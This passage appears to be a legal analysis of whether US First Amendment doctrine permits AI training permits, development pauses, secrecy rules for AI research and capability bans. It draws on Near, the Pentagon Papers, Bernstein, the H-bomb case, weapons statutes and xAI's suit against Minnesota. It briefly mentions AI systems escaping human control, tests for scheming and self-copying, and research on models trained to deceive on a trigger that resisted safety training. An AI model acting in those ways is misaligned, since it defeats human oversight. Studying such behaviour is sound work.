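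Congress's evidence would probably be much stronger for some bans than others. Congress can point to tests in which existing models break into computer networks, and it can commission experiments on how much models help people work with pathogens. For a system that nobody has built, it would have to reason from smaller incidents, such as the escapes from human control that Sanders and Casar cited. A careful Congress would hold hearings with sceptics as well as alarmed researchers, publish findings, and explain why it chose one prediction over another. If a committee report only quoted the most frightening forecasts, a court would be more likely to send the case back for more evidence, as the Supreme Court did with the cable rule in 1994.

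Some of the best evidence may be secret, because publishing a detailed report of how a model helped design a weapon could be dangerous. In the TikTok case, the government submitted classified evidence that the company's lawyers could not see, and the Court decided the case without it. Justice Gorsuch approved of that decision, writing that secret evidence raises "obvious constitutional concerns".

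## Can the government require a licence, order a pause or keep AI research secret?

A company needs the government's permission to sell a new drug, market a new type of aircraft or run a nuclear reactor, and few people regard these rules as a threat to free speech. Mark and Scher use all three as examples for AI regulation. The reactor rules may be the closest fit, because a company needs a permit to build the plant and then a licence to operate it. If training a model is conduct, Congress can require a permit on similar terms. But if training is speech, or if a rule also covers material that is clearly speech, such as research papers, a law that stops people beforehand is harder to defend than one that punishes them afterwards.

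An editor who faces prosecution has already published the story, so readers can judge whether it deserved punishment, and the government has to convince a jury before the editor goes to prison. When a censor refuses permission, the public never sees the story and cannot tell whether he abused his power. People who will need his approval again also learn not to annoy him. In the *Bernstein* encryption case, Fletcher cited evidence of this from software vendors, who said the export rules gave them a considerable incentive to keep their complaints to themselves.

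The difference also matters to someone willing to break the rule. A person charged under a criminal law can argue at trial that the law is unconstitutional, but someone who disobeys a court order usually cannot challenge the order this way, and may go to prison for contempt even if the judge should never have issued the order.

### Court orders against publication

In the 1920s, Minnesota let judges close "malicious, scandalous and defamatory" newspapers as public nuisances. One judge closed the *Saturday Press*, whose publisher, Jay Near, had accused Minneapolis officials of protecting gangsters. In *Near v. Minnesota* (1931), the Supreme Court ruled for Near by five votes to four, reasoning that the chief purpose of the free press guarantee was to prevent restraints before publication. Officials who thought Near had lied about them could sue him for libel. The Court allowed a few exceptions,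 such as stopping a newspaper from printing the sailing dates of troop ships in wartime.

Forty years later the government tried to use that exception. In June 1971 the *New York Times* and the *Washington Post* began publishing the Pentagon Papers, a classified history of American decisions about Vietnam, and the Nixon administration asked the courts to stop publication. The Supreme Court refused, six to three, because the government had not met its heavy burden of justifying the restraint.

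The Court's opinion was a few sentences long, and all nine justices wrote separately. Lawyers usually quote the test in Justice Stewart's opinion, joined by Justice White, which would have required proof that publication would surely cause "direct, immediate, and irreparable damage" to the country. Mark and Scher slightly overstate the test's authority by presenting it as the Court's rule.

White, joined by Stewart, wrote that he would have no difficulty upholding convictions on facts that would not justify an order against publication. On that view, Congress might be able to punish a researcher for revealing a dangerous method in a paper even if no judge could have blocked its publication.

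### Licences with safeguards

A licensing rule lets some speech through, so courts do not always apply the Pentagon Papers test to it. They look mainly at how officials decide whether to grant a licence.

Maryland once required cinemas to submit every film to a board of censors. Ronald Freedman showed a film in Baltimore without submitting it, although the state agreed that the board would have approved it. In *Freedman v. Maryland* (1965) the Supreme Court overturned his conviction and set out safeguards for any such system:

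- The censor must decide within a short, fixed period.
- The courts must be able to rule promptly.
- The censor must go to court to suppress the film, and must prove that the law allows it.

The Court meant these deadlines to be very short. It pointed to a possible model, a New York procedure in which a judge held a trial within a day of the parties filing their cases and ruled within two days of the trial's end.

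The justices have since disagreed about whether the government must always be the one to go to court. In a 1990 case about licences for sexually oriented businesses, Justice O'Connor's lead opinion dropped that requirement because applicants with a business at stake were likely to sue anyway. A company that has spent billions of dollars on data centres would have at least as much reason to sue.

The rule is lighter still for permits that don't depend on anyone's message. Chicago required a permit for park events with more than fifty people, and a group that wanted to hold rallies for legalising marijuana objected. In *Thomas v. Chicago Park District* (2002), the Supreme Court unanimously held that the city did not need the *Freedman* safeguards, because it was managing the use of its parks, not censoring speech. The city still needed standards definite enough to guide its officials and let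 a court check their decisions. Chicago's rules listed the grounds for refusal and gave officials at most 28 days to decide. Mark and Scher go too far when they write that a content-neutral scheme needs no procedural safeguards, because a permit that officials could refuse for any reason would have failed even in *Thomas*.

### Why the Bernstein panel rejected export licensing

The encryption rules gave officials almost unlimited freedom to decide, case by case, whether an export was "consistent with U.S. national security and foreign policy interests". They had 90 days to decide unless they referred the application to the President, who had no deadline. A rejected applicant could appeal within the agency, which had to answer in "a reasonable time", but no court could review the final decision.

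Fletcher found that this system failed the first two *Freedman* requirements, so she did not need to consider the third. She added that court review would have achieved little, because a judge would have had no criteria to apply. The government did not argue that Bernstein's code created an emergency of the kind claimed in the Pentagon Papers case.

The government's main defence was that the export rules were a general law that happened to affect some speech. The Supreme Court had used building permits as an example of such a law in a 1988 case about newspaper vending racks. It reasoned that a city could abuse its permit system to stop a hostile newspaper from building a printing plant, but that this was too clumsy a way of censoring the press to justify striking the system down in advance. Fletcher answered that the encryption rules applied directly to scientific expression and regularly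 put it before a censor. Judge Nelson, in dissent, agreed with the government that the rules were a general law, since they also covered encryption hardware. He thought Bernstein should have challenged only their application to his own work.

The *Bernstein* opinion was withdrawn, and part of it is now out of date. All three judges agreed that the purpose of a licensing rule did not matter, so a neutral rule needed the same safeguards as one meant to censor. *Thomas*, decided three years later, relaxed the safeguards for neutral permits. The objection to unlimited discretion holds under both decisions.

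### A permit before training

Mark and Scher conclude that courts would probably uphold approval rules for AI even if the First Amendment protects AI development. They regard such rules as an "administrative" prior restraint, which courts allow if officials follow clear standards, decide promptly, accept court review and carry the burden of justifying a refusal.

This conclusion is strongest for a permit based on computing power. Because such a permit does not depend on the model's output, a court could treat it like Chicago's park permits, or even like a building permit. The building comparison is imperfect because a newspaper builds a printing plant perhaps once in a generation, while a leading AI company would need approval for every large model. An administration that disliked the company's politics would have many chances to delay it, and the company would know this when deciding what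 its chatbot may say about the President.

Much therefore depends on how definite the standards are. The *Bernstein* panel found "consistent with national security" too vague. A judge could check a refusal if the rule required the department to approve a run unless the developer fails to secure the weights or an earlier model has failed a named test for self-copying. The Sanders–Casar bill would leave these rules to the new department, so nobody can yet say whether they would be definite enough. Wilkins describes the secretary's power to move the threshold for "advanced" AI as total authority, but it is less worrying if the threshold applies equally to everyone. A power to refuse a particular company without fixed criteria would be much worse.

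Officials can watch a film in an evening but may need months to examine a plan for a frontier model, so a court that insisted on *Freedman*'s timetable would make serious review impossible. A 90-day deadline, with one extension for stated reasons, seems defensible for a neutral permit. If officials missed the deadline, it would be safer for the statute to let the developer go straight to a judge than to grant approval automatically, because a backlog could then lead to the release of a dangerous model.

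Mark and Scher's argument is weaker when the permit depends on what a model tells people. They say approval rules are far from censorship because safety tests look for misconduct such as scheming and power-seeking, but they concede that a court could still call those tests content-based. The government could then no longer rely on *Thomas*, and would probably need both the *Freedman* safeguards and a justification that satisfies strict scrutiny. For the justification, they rely on *Humanitarian Law Project*, in which the government did not have to show that an attack was imminent. That case helps, but it concerned a criminal ban, not a licence.

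Developers could raise these objections in court before the department had refused anyone a licence. As Fletcher explained, a person may challenge a licensing law without first applying for a licence if the law gives officials too much power over speech.

### A pause until an agency exists

The Sanders–Casar pause would last until the new department is fully staffed and has set clear rules. Mark and Scher warn that if the First Amendment protects AI, moratoriums on development come close to the restraints the Supreme Court rejected in *Near* and the Pentagon Papers case.

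That warning may be a little strong, because a pause on every training run above 10^25 operations gives no official the power to choose between companies, which is the main danger of licensing. The Supreme Court suggested in the newspaper-rack case that a city might use a content-neutral rule to ban a manner of speaking outright, even where it could not give the mayor unlimited discretion to license it. A court might therefore treat the pause as an ordinary ban and apply intermediate scrutiny.

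Developers would reply that the pause is the first stage of a licensing system, before applications open. The Supreme Court has rejected licensing rules that permit "delay without limit", and *Bernstein*'s 90-day limit failed because the President could take as long as he liked. Once applications open, a developer can challenge a missed deadline or ask a judge to review the reasons for a refusal, but during the pause there is no application, decision or deadline for a judge to examine.

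The pause also ends only when the government acts, so an administration could prolong it by leaving posts empty or the rules unfinished. "Fully staffed" is an awkward condition because large departments nearly always have vacancies.

Even a cooperative administration could take a long time. According to Mark and Scher, creating an agency can take years. The White House budget office may then spend up to 90 days reviewing an important draft rule, the public normally gets 30 to 60 days to comment, and a second review can take another 90 days. The agency may also need separate clearance, which can take more than 200 days, before sending the same questions to ten or more companies. Congress could waive much of this procedure, as Mark and Scher urge.

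A fixed end date would remove most of the problem. Congress could make the pause expire after a year unless it voted again, or let developers apply for provisional permits if the department was late. Either change would also help under intermediate scrutiny, because the government could show that it had stopped people for no longer than it needed to write the rules.

None of this applies if a court decides that training is conduct rather than speech. In March 2026 Sanders and Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez proposed a halt to building or upgrading AI data centres until Congress passed a law expressly ending it, according to the Washington Examiner's *Bernie Sanders and AOC announce bill placing moratorium on AI data centers*. That pause is at least as open-ended as the one on training, but it faces a weaker free-speech objection because it applies to buildings.

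### The H-bomb article

The best-known American court order against publishing dangerous science concerned *The Progressive*, a political magazine in Madison, Wisconsin. In February 1979 Howard Morland, a freelance writer, finished an article for it called "The H-Bomb Secret: How We Got It, Why We're Telling It". He said he had used only unclassified sources to work out how a hydrogen bomb operates. The editors believed official secrecy kept the public out of the debate about nuclear weapons. One of them sent the article to the Department of Energy and asked it to check the technical details. Officials replied that a significant portion was secret and offered to help rewrite it. The magazine refused, and the government sued on 8 March.

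The government relied on the Atomic Energy Act of 1954, which classes all data on the design, manufacture or use of atomic weapons as Restricted Data until officials declassify it. Such information is "born secret", even if a private citizen works it out independently. Goodale (1979), in *'Born Classified'*, pointed out that the government did not have to show that anyone had classified the information or leaked it. The Act makes it a crime to disclose Restricted Data with reason to believe it will be used to injure the United States or help a foreign nation, and lets the government seek an injunction.

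In *United States v. Progressive, Inc.* (W.D. Wis. 1979), Judge Robert Warren blocked publication of Howard Morland's article on the hydrogen bomb, first with a temporary order on 9 March and then with a preliminary injunction on 26 March. He admitted that "one does not build a hydrogen bomb in the basement", but he thought the article could help a medium-sized country avoid blind alleys in developing one. Only five countries then had the weapon. The physicist Hans Bethe had sworn that the public literature did not contain the design Morland described.

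Warren did not follow the Pentagon Papers decision because those documents were historical, the government had shown little risk beyond embarrassment, and no specific statute had applied. He compared Morland's article to the troop movements mentioned in *Near*. He decided the case on a "disparity of risk", because wrongly silencing the magazine would infringe a cherished right, while wrongly letting it publish might help cause an irreversible nuclear war. He barred only the technical passages and saw no plausible reason why the public needed them to debate nuclear policy.

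The magazine then found that the government had declassified two documents by mistake and left them on open shelves at the Los Alamos Scientific Library for several years. One revealed all three concepts that the government called the essential secret of the bomb. In June, the U.S. District Court for the Western District of Wisconsin refused to lift the injunction. Judge Warren held that the government's mistake had not put the documents in the public domain. He also dismissed recent press reports as too vague, finding that only Morland's article explained all three concepts accurately and in detail.

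Other people soon published what Warren had tried to keep secret. Physicists at Argonne National Laboratory wrote to Senator John Glenn listing published sources that revealed the secret. The Department of Energy classified their letter, and seven newspapers printed it, according to MTSU's *United States v. Progressive Inc. (W.D. Wis.) (1979)*. Charles Hansen, a private citizen, then described the secret in a letter to Senator Charles Percy, which a newspaper published. The government gave up the case, and the Seventh Circuit vacated the injunction. The enforced silence lasted six months and nineteen days, according to *The H Bomb Case*. Morland's article appeared in November.

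Warren's opinion carries less weight than MTSU suggests in describing it as a continuing precedent for classification decisions. A trial judge's ruling doesn't bind other courts, and the appeals court threw out the order before anyone had reviewed its reasoning. The born-secret rule remains in force, but the Supreme Court has never decided whether it is constitutional. Still, the case shows that a judge who takes the Pentagon Papers test seriously can issue an injunction if the feared disaster is large enough.

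### Classifying AI research

Congress could copy the Atomic Energy Act and treat certain AI discoveries as secret from the moment someone makes them. Warren's opinion cited a warning from the Federation of American Scientists that non-nuclear technologies, such as genetic engineering, might one day produce findings too dangerous to publish.

Mark and Scher expect classification to face the hardest test, because an order to suppress a research paper would have to meet the Pentagon Papers standard. They wrote in September 2025 that nobody had yet demonstrated AI causing destruction, whereas the government in 1979 could point to bombs that had exploded. The government has more evidence now, including the escapes from human control that Sanders and Casar cite, but that evidence concerns particular systems, and to stop a paper officials would have to show what would happen if people read it. A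 better training method does no harm until someone finds the data, pays for the computing power and uses the method to build a dangerous model.

The chain of events Warren accepted was similar, since a foreign government would also have needed factories and scientists. But a hydrogen bomb design has very little use except in making bombs, while the training method behind a dangerous model may also improve translation software and medical research. Suppressing the method would therefore harm the public much more. Fletcher also distinguished controls on products from efforts to stop the flow of scientific ideas, which she thought "strike deep into the heartland of the First Amendment".

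Mark and Scher are probably right that classification is the hardest measure to defend, although the term could cover several kinds of rule. A law that only punished disclosure after the fact would not be a prior restraint, but a court would probably apply strict scrutiny because the law would depend on the subject of the research. A rule requiring scientists to get clearance before publishing would be a content-based licence and would need at least the *Freedman* safeguards. Only an injunction against a particular paper would directly raise the Pentagon Papers test.

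The government has much more power over people who agree to secrecy. In 1980 the Supreme Court made Frank Snepp, a former CIA officer, hand over the profits of a book because he had broken his promise to submit it for review. If an AI company took on secret government work, its staff could be bound in the same way. Scientists can also keep secrets without any law. In 1940 American physicists voluntarily withheld a finding that graphite would work well in a reactor, while German scientists, who had measured graphite wrongly, turned to scarce heavy water.

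Secrecy would also be hard to enforce. Prosecutors often avoid trials over leaks because the evidence may reveal more secrets, and Mark and Scher note that people can develop and share AI on personal computers. This matters legally because the Supreme Court held in 1976 that a judge considering an order against publication must ask whether it would work. An order silencing one American author would achieve little if several labs had found the same method or a foreign team had posted it online.

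## What do bans on weapons and other dangerous technologies show?

Federal law already sets long prison terms for making certain weapons. In their summary of the superintelligence ban, its sponsors, Sanders and Casar, call the bill's 20-year maximum "similar to existing penalties related to unlawfully developing nuclear weapons". The weapons statutes show that Congress can punish people for building something before anyone uses it. But they mostly cover objects with few or no peaceful uses, and they punish people who know what they are making.

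### The nuclear comparison

The sponsors' comparison understates the penalty for building a bomb. The U.S. Code makes it a crime to "knowingly participate in the development of" an atomic weapon, or to make, acquire or possess one. Since 2004 the sentence has been 25 years to life, with a fine of up to $2 million. Before then the maximum was ten years, unless the offender meant to injure the United States or help a foreign country. Tom's Hardware's *Bernie Sanders proposes 20 year prison sentence for AI devs* described the AI bill's penalty as on a par with the one for making a nuclear weapon, but the bill's maximum is five years shorter than the nuclear minimum.

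The sponsors may have had a different crime in mind. The U.S. Code's *Explosives and Other Dangerous Articles* (2022) sets a maximum sentence of 20 years for willfully taking part in the nuclear weapons programme of a terrorist organisation or a state sponsor of terrorism. The same maximum applies to most crimes involving nuclear material, such as stealing plutonium, if nobody dies.

The Sanders–Casar pause is more like the rule against building a nuclear reactor without a licence. Breaking that rule is also a crime, but the usual maximum sentence is ten years, and the prosecutor must show that the builder acted willfully. Someone who broke the pause on advanced AI could get up to 20 years, and the prosecutor would only have to show recklessness.

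### What the other weapons laws punish

Sentences for other weapons vary widely, but every one of these offences requires knowledge or intent.

| Law | Act banned | State of mind | Prison term |
|---|---|---|---|
| Atomic weapons (42 U.S.C. 2122, 2272) | Helping to develop, making or possessing one | Knowledge | 25 years to life |
| Smallpox virus (18 U.S.C. 175c) | Making, engineering, possessing or transferring it | Knowledge | 25 years to life |
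| Biological weapons (18 U.S.C. 175(a)) | Developing, making or possessing an agent for use as a weapon | Knowledge, and a purpose that is not peaceful | Up to life |
| Biological agents (18 U.S.C. 175(b)) | Possessing a type or amount that no peaceful purpose justifies | Knowledge | Up to 10 years |
| Chemical weapons (18 U.S.C. 229) | Developing, making, possessing or using one | Knowledge; chemicals intended for peaceful use are exempt | Any term of years; life or death if someone dies |
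| Machine guns (18 U.S.C. 922(o)) | Possessing or transferring one, or a part that converts a gun into one | Knowledge | Up to 10 years |
| Bomb-making lessons (18 U.S.C. 842(p)) | Teaching or distributing instructions | Intent that someone use them for a violent federal crime, or knowledge that the recipient plans to | Up to 20 years |

Congress restricts smallpox more tightly than other germs. Under the general law in the U.S. Code, a vaccine laboratory can defend its stock of a dangerous microbe by pointing to its research. The smallpox section has no such defence, and only the Secretary of Health and Human Services can authorise work with the virus. When Congress passed that section in 2004, it found "no legitimate reason" for a private person or company to have smallpox or an atomic weapon without explicit government permission.

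### Challenges to these laws

Most constitutional challenges to these weapons laws have had little to do with free speech. Carol Anne Bond, a microbiologist, spread irritant chemicals on the car, mailbox and door of a woman who was pregnant by Bond's husband. The woman suffered a minor thumb burn, and federal prosecutors charged Bond with using a chemical weapon. The U.S. Code's *Chemical Weapons* (2011) covers any chemical that can kill, temporarily incapacitate or permanently harm people or animals, unless it is intended for a peaceful purpose. The statute bans a long list of acts, which the Department of Justice quoted at the start of its *Brief for the United States*.

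In *Bond v. United States* (2014), the Supreme Court unanimously ruled for Bond. Six justices read the law as not covering a local assault, because Congress had not clearly said it meant to take over crimes that states normally handle. The other three thought the law did cover her, but that Congress had no power to reach her conduct. The case suggests how a court might treat the Sanders–Casar ban on models that deceive humans. Judges might read the ban as covering only dangerous deception, rather than strike it down because it could also cover a program that bluffs at poker.

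Machine-gun owners have challenged the federal ban mainly under the commerce power and the Second Amendment, and have usually lost. In 1996 a federal appeals court upheld the ban over a dissent by Samuel Alito, now a Supreme Court justice, who thought Congress had not shown a sufficient link to interstate commerce. More recently the Eleventh Circuit, which covers Florida, Georgia and Alabama, rejected a Second Amendment defence from a man who pleaded guilty to possessing three machine-gun conversion devices, as USCCA's *Eleventh Circuit Says Machine Guns Are Not Protected by the Second Amendment* explains.

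One machine-gun case did involve a free-speech defense. Kristopher Ervin sold thin metal cards etched with the outline of a part that makes a semi-automatic rifle fire automatically. According to the ATF, the federal firearms and explosives agency, he called the card a pen holder, a novelty and a "political sculpture". The gun-rights blog my2atoday (2021) reported that his lawyers argued the First Amendment protected the card, and that nobody was known to have converted a gun with one. In April 2023 a Florida jury convicted Ervin and Matthew Hoover, who had promoted the cards online. The Eleventh Circuit later heard their appeal, according to AmmoLand's *Eleventh Circuit Hears Appeal in CRS Firearms AutoKeyCard Case*.

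Ervin's card resembles a file of model weights in one respect, because neither works until somebody adds tools and effort. The comparison favours the government, since the jury evidently saw the card as an unfinished part rather than a drawing of one. But the card was etched metal that a buyer could cut up and put into a rifle, so the verdict offers little guidance on a file of weights.

### Teaching people to make bombs

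The law on bomb-making lessons is the only one in the table that directly punishes speech. It grew out of the 1995 bombing of a federal building in Oklahoma City. Within hours, someone posted a recipe for a similar bomb online, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Bomb-Making Online* (2003). Senator Dianne Feinstein proposed a ban on such instructions, but free-speech objections helped delay it over three Congresses.

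In a 1997 report that Congress had requested, the Justice Department warned that the First Amendment would put "substantial constraints" on any indiscriminate ban on bomb-making information, because the government can rarely punish people for publishing truthful information that they obtained lawfully. The department saw much less difficulty in punishing someone who shares instructions intending them to help a crime, or knowing that a particular recipient plans to commit one. Congress wrote both conditions into the law it passed in 1999.

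Courts have upheld both parts. In 2003 Rodney Coronado, an environmental activist who had been imprisoned for arson, explained to an audience in San Diego how he had made a fire bomb. Prosecutors charged him with intending the lesson to help others commit arson. In *U.S. v. Coronado*, a federal trial judge rejected his argument that the law was too broad and too vague. The jury could not agree on a verdict, and Coronado later pleaded guilty.

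The other part, which requires only knowledge of the recipient's plans, came before the Fourth Circuit, the federal appeals court for Maryland, the Carolinas and the Virginias. Christopher Arthur sold military-style manuals and training in North Carolina. After a customer died in a violent incident in 2020, the FBI found 14 live pipe bombs matching Arthur's manuals in the customer's home. It then sent an informant, who told Arthur that federal agents had visited the informant's house and would return. Arthur spent three hours teaching him to defend the house with explosives. A jury convicted Arthur, and the judge sentenced him to the maximum 20 years for the lesson and 25 years in total, including other weapons charges.

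In *United States of America v. Christopher Clark Arthur* (2025), the Fourth Circuit upheld the law by two votes to one. Arthur argued that the law punished so much protected speech by other people that nobody could be convicted under it, but he did not claim that the First Amendment protected his own lesson. Judge Agee answered that the knowledge requirement confines the law mostly to speech that is an integral part of a crime, which the First Amendment does not protect. He treated the lesson as functionally the same as handing over the explosives, in a passage reprinted by the legal blog The Volokh Conspiracy (2025). Judge Gregory dissented, objecting to punishing a speaker who did not personally intend a crime. He shared Arthur's concern for physics teachers and military instructors who discuss explosives, according to Law360's *4th Circ. Upholds 25-Year Sentence For Bomb Instruction*.

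The two bomb-making cases matter most for the proposed ban on models that give "uplift" to people designing weapons. A developer whose model can explain how to make a nerve agent normally does not know that a particular user plans an attack, so a law copied from the bomb-making statute would rarely apply to them. A law without that knowledge requirement would be close to the indiscriminate ban that the government's own lawyers warned against in 1997.

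Defenders of the uplift ban have a good reply, also from Arthur's case. He sold manuals to the public, but prosecutors charged him for a private lesson adapted to one man's house. A chatbot that answers follow-up questions and corrects mistakes is more like that lesson than a manual, and Congress could reasonably think it helps a beginner more than a manual does.

### Why most of these laws avoid free-speech objections

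The other laws in the table cover bombs, microbes, chemicals and guns. Possessing a vial of smallpox does not communicate a message, so a court can uphold the ban without choosing a level of First Amendment review.

These laws also leave the science open. In the Biological Weapons Anti-Terrorism Act of 1989, Congress stated that it did not intend to restrict peaceful research. Scientists published the smallpox virus's genetic sequence in the 1990s, and anyone can still read it, even though making the virus from it carries a prison sentence of at least 25 years. In 2018 a Canadian team published the method it had used to rebuild horsepox, an extinct relative of smallpox, from DNA ordered by mail. Some biosecurity experts criticised the decision to publish, but publishing the method was not a crime.

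The Atomic Energy Act is an exception among weapons laws because it restricts data as well as bombs. For that reason, the government went to court over a magazine article on the hydrogen bomb but not over an article on smallpox genetics.

Mark and Scher use the nuclear case to show which parts of AI the government might control. They compare computer chips to fissile material and new algorithms to nuclear physics. Physicists had openly discovered most of the science behind the atomic bomb before the war, but only a government could supply the factories. On this view, the law most likely to survive a constitutional challenge would control chips, data centres and large training runs, but not research papers. Mark and Scher go further and think classifying some AI research is sound policy.

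Controlling computing hardware may not work for as long as controlling uranium has. A nuclear bomb will always need fissile material, but better algorithms let developers build equally capable models with less computation. The government would therefore face growing pressure to restrict the algorithms as well.

### Where AI differs

An AI model is a file that its owner can copy at almost no cost. Courts that considered encryption software and 3D-printed gun files have not agreed on when such files are speech, so a model's legal status is open to argument in a way that a bomb's is not. A laboratory can also test whether a sample meets the legal definition of smallpox, which includes any derivative of the main strain that shares more than 85 percent of the virus's gene sequence. No comparable measurement exists for a model's ability to deceive people or speed up AI research.

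A model also has many lawful uses. Congress could not plausibly find "no legitimate reason" for a company to own a system that writes software and answers medical questions, even if the same system can break into computers. The chemical and biological weapons laws deal with mixed uses by allowing people to possess dangerous substances for peaceful purposes, whereas a ban on a capability applies regardless of the owner's purpose. Sanders and Casar could reply that superintelligence should be treated like smallpox, since no private company should own a system able to overthrow the government. That reply is much weaker for the lesser traits on their list, some of which may describe products already on sale.

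Someone who builds a bomb knows that it is a bomb, but an AI developer may discover a prohibited ability only by testing the finished model. The closest parallel in biology is research that alters a virus to see whether it spreads more easily. In 2011, two teams reported that they had made bird flu spread through the air between ferrets. The U.S. government responded to this kind of work by pausing new federal funding for some of it from 2014 to 2017, rather than prosecuting the scientists. But private companies pay for most frontier AI, so withholding federal money would do little to slow them.

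The U.S. Code's *Chemical Weapons* exempts an otherwise innocent person who, in an emergency, holds a chemical weapon while trying to destroy or seize it. Congress could write a similar exemption for AI developers who unexpectedly find that their model has a banned ability. A company could then report the ability and delete the model without confessing to illegal possession. Without such an exemption, its staff might be safest not testing for the ability at all.

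### Is there a right to do research?

A scientist could argue that a ban on training certain models violates a constitutional right to do research. John Robertson, a law professor, made the best-known case for such a right in a 1977 article, while Congress was considering limits on recombinant DNA, the technique of combining genes from different organisms. He reasoned that the freedom to publish findings means little if the government can forbid the work that produces them, so the First Amendment should protect research too. He accepted that officials may restrict dangerous methods, but he argued that they may not stop an experiment because they fear what people would learn from it.

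The argument returned after scientists in Scotland cloned a sheep named Dolly. Supporters of a right to research thought bans on human cloning suppressed knowledge that legislators found disturbing. In 2001 and 2003 the House passed bills with prison terms of up to ten years for cloning human embryos, even for research, but the Senate passed neither. Michigan has banned human cloning since 1998, also with a ten-year maximum, and no court has struck the law down.

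Opponents reply that an experiment is conduct, because a researcher who creates an embryo changes something in the world, and learning from the result does not turn the act into speech. They can cite a 1965 case in which the Supreme Court let the government refuse to let a man travel to Cuba to learn about conditions there. The Court held that the right to speak and publish does not include an unrestrained right to gather information.

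The Supreme Court has never decided whether the Constitution protects scientific research. A federal trial judge in Illinois rejected the idea in a 1978 case about experiments on fetuses. Appeals courts later struck down bans on fetal experiments in Louisiana, Utah and Arizona because doctors could not tell an experiment from a treatment, but they did not recognise a right to research. The Supreme Court's strongest support for such a right is probably the sentence in *Sorrell* that treats the creation of information as speech, though that case was about pharmacy records.

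Even if courts accepted Robertson's theory, it would do little for a company that trains a prohibited model to sell. Congress would be worried about what the model might do, and Robertson thought the government could prevent that kind of harm. The theory would be more useful in challenging a rule that kept algorithms secret, or in defending academic researchers, whose work Mark and Scher expect the First Amendment to protect.

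A ban on any AI system that deceives humans could make it a crime to build such a system in order to study it. In 2024 researchers at Anthropic trained models to behave deceptively when they saw a certain trigger, and found that standard safety training did not reliably remove the behaviour. An exemption for "bona fide research", the phrase in the biological weapons law, would protect such experiments without waiting for the Supreme Court to recognise a new right, though Congress would have to stop companies from using the exemption for ordinary product development.

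## What have courts decided about AI laws so far?

Several states have had to defend AI laws in court, but no judge has ruled on a law that forbids training a model. xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, has sued Minnesota, California and Colorado. Political commentators and campaigners have challenged laws on election deepfakes, which are realistic fake images, audio or video of real people. Most orders so far decide only whether a state may enforce its law while the suit continues, and a challenger can lose that dispute without the judge addressing free speech.

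### Minnesota's ban on "nudification"

In early 2026, users of Grok's new image-editing feature made sexualised pictures of real people. One estimate put the total at 3 million in 11 days, including 23,000 that appeared to show children. Minnesota's legislature responded by passing HF 1606, with one vote against. The governor signed it on 7 May 2026, and it took effect on 1 August.

The law bars anyone who controls a website, app or other software from letting users turn a photo of an identifiable person into a realistic image showing an "intimate part" that the original did not show. The state can seek up to $500,000 each time a company lets somebody access, download or use a service for this purpose, and victims can sue for damages. Constantin (2026) reports in *DOJ backs xAI in fight over Minnesota nudify ban* that, according to xAI's complaint, a company is liable whether or not it knew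 about the image or intended it.

xAI relies mainly on the overbreadth doctrine. People normally have to show that a law violates their own rights, but in free-speech cases they may attack a law because of what it does to others, who might stay silent rather than risk a penalty. The challenger must show that a substantial number of the law's uses are unconstitutional, measured against its legitimate ones. xAI accepts that Minnesota may stop people from spreading fake nudes of real people without their consent. It objects that the law also covers images made with consent, images nobody shares, medical and religious illustrations, political parody and pictures of shirtless men.

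Some of these examples follow directly from the law's text. Minnesota's definition of "intimate part" comes from its sexual assault laws and includes the inner thigh. Techdirt's *Judge* (2026) quotes the legal commentator Kathryn Tewson, who reads the law as forbidding Grok to replace her sundress with a bikini in a photo of herself at her request. The parody example is weaker, because the law covers only images realistic enough to convince a reasonable person.

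In 2020 the Minnesota Supreme Court applied strict scrutiny and upheld the state's ban on sharing private sexual images, partly because the ban required intent and lack of consent and made exceptions for uses such as journalism. The ruling showed the legislature how to write a law more likely to survive a constitutional challenge, but HF 1606 has none of these limits.

The state's main answer is that xAI isn't speaking. In its *Memorandum of Law in Opposition to X.AI’s Motion for a Preliminary Injunction* (Minnesota Attorney General's Office, 2026), the state describes Grok's image generator as a tool that users make pictures with, and HF 1606 as a rule about which features a tool may have. It cites the rulings on gun files and DVD-unlocking code, along with *Garcia*, and borrows an analogy from *Green* that distinguishes selling lock picks to bookshop burglars from reading the books.

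Defenders of a ban on dangerous capabilities would make much the same argument, but it works better for them than for Minnesota. A feature that breaks into computers is dangerous because of what it does to the computers, whereas HF 1606 defines the forbidden feature by the content of the images it produces.

Minnesota also argues that xAI cannot assert its users' rights, because the company bans users who nudify people and has sued some of them. That argument is fair for abusive users but much less convincing for people who edit pictures of themselves, since xAI's policy, as Constantin describes it, forbids only images made without consent.

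### Why the trial judge refused to suspend the law

Judge Donovan Frank had to weigh whether xAI would probably win, whether it would suffer irreparable harm in the meantime, how that harm compared with the harm to others from suspending the law, and the public interest. The last two factors merge when the government is the opposing party.

xAI sued on 27 July, nearly three months after the governor signed the law, and asked for an emergency order two days later. Frank refused that request on 31 July. In his *Order* (Frank, 2026), he wrote that such a delay suggests "harm is not immediate". On 4 September he refused a preliminary injunction as well. He again relied on the delay, reasoning that a company which truly feared irreparable harm would have acted sooner. He added that the balance of harms "tips steeply in favor of the State", according to the Minnesota Attorney General's Office's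 *Judge again denies X.AI’s attempt to block Minnesota’s AI nudification ban* (2026).

Frank ruled against xAI mainly because it had delayed, which AI Challenge Watch's docket page, *X.AI LLC v. Ellison*, describes as a lack of diligence. The page also notes that he did not discuss xAI's chances of winning. He left open the possibility of a permanent injunction later, as MLex (2026) reports, so xAI could still win the case.

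Mike Masnick, who wrote the Techdirt article, thinks Frank focused too much on timing and missed serious defects in the law. His view has some support in a 1976 case, where the Supreme Court's lead opinion treated even a brief loss of First Amendment freedoms as irreparable harm. But Frank was following his own appeals court, the Eighth Circuit. Earlier in 2026, in *Maixner v. Eidsness*, it threw out an injunction because the trial judge had presumed irreparable harm once the challengers seemed likely to win their First Amendment claim.

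Minnesota's lawyers also pointed out that opponents of the state's ban on prediction markets had sued sooner. That ban was due to take effect on the same day as HF 1606, but its opponents had filed three lawsuits by 3 June, early enough for a judge to rule on 27 July.

Frank's treatment of the balance of harms is harder to defend. Minnesota has a strong interest in stopping fake nudes, which xAI did not dispute. But a state has no legitimate interest in enforcing the unconstitutional parts of a law, so it's hard to say which side the balance favours without first asking whether the law is valid.

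The state argued that xAI faced only financial losses, which damages could repair. That argument seems weak too, because states are generally immune from damages suits in federal court, and the Eighth Circuit held in 1996 that unrecoverable losses may count as irreparable. That rule would matter a lot to a company forced to abandon a training run.

### The appeal to the Eighth Circuit

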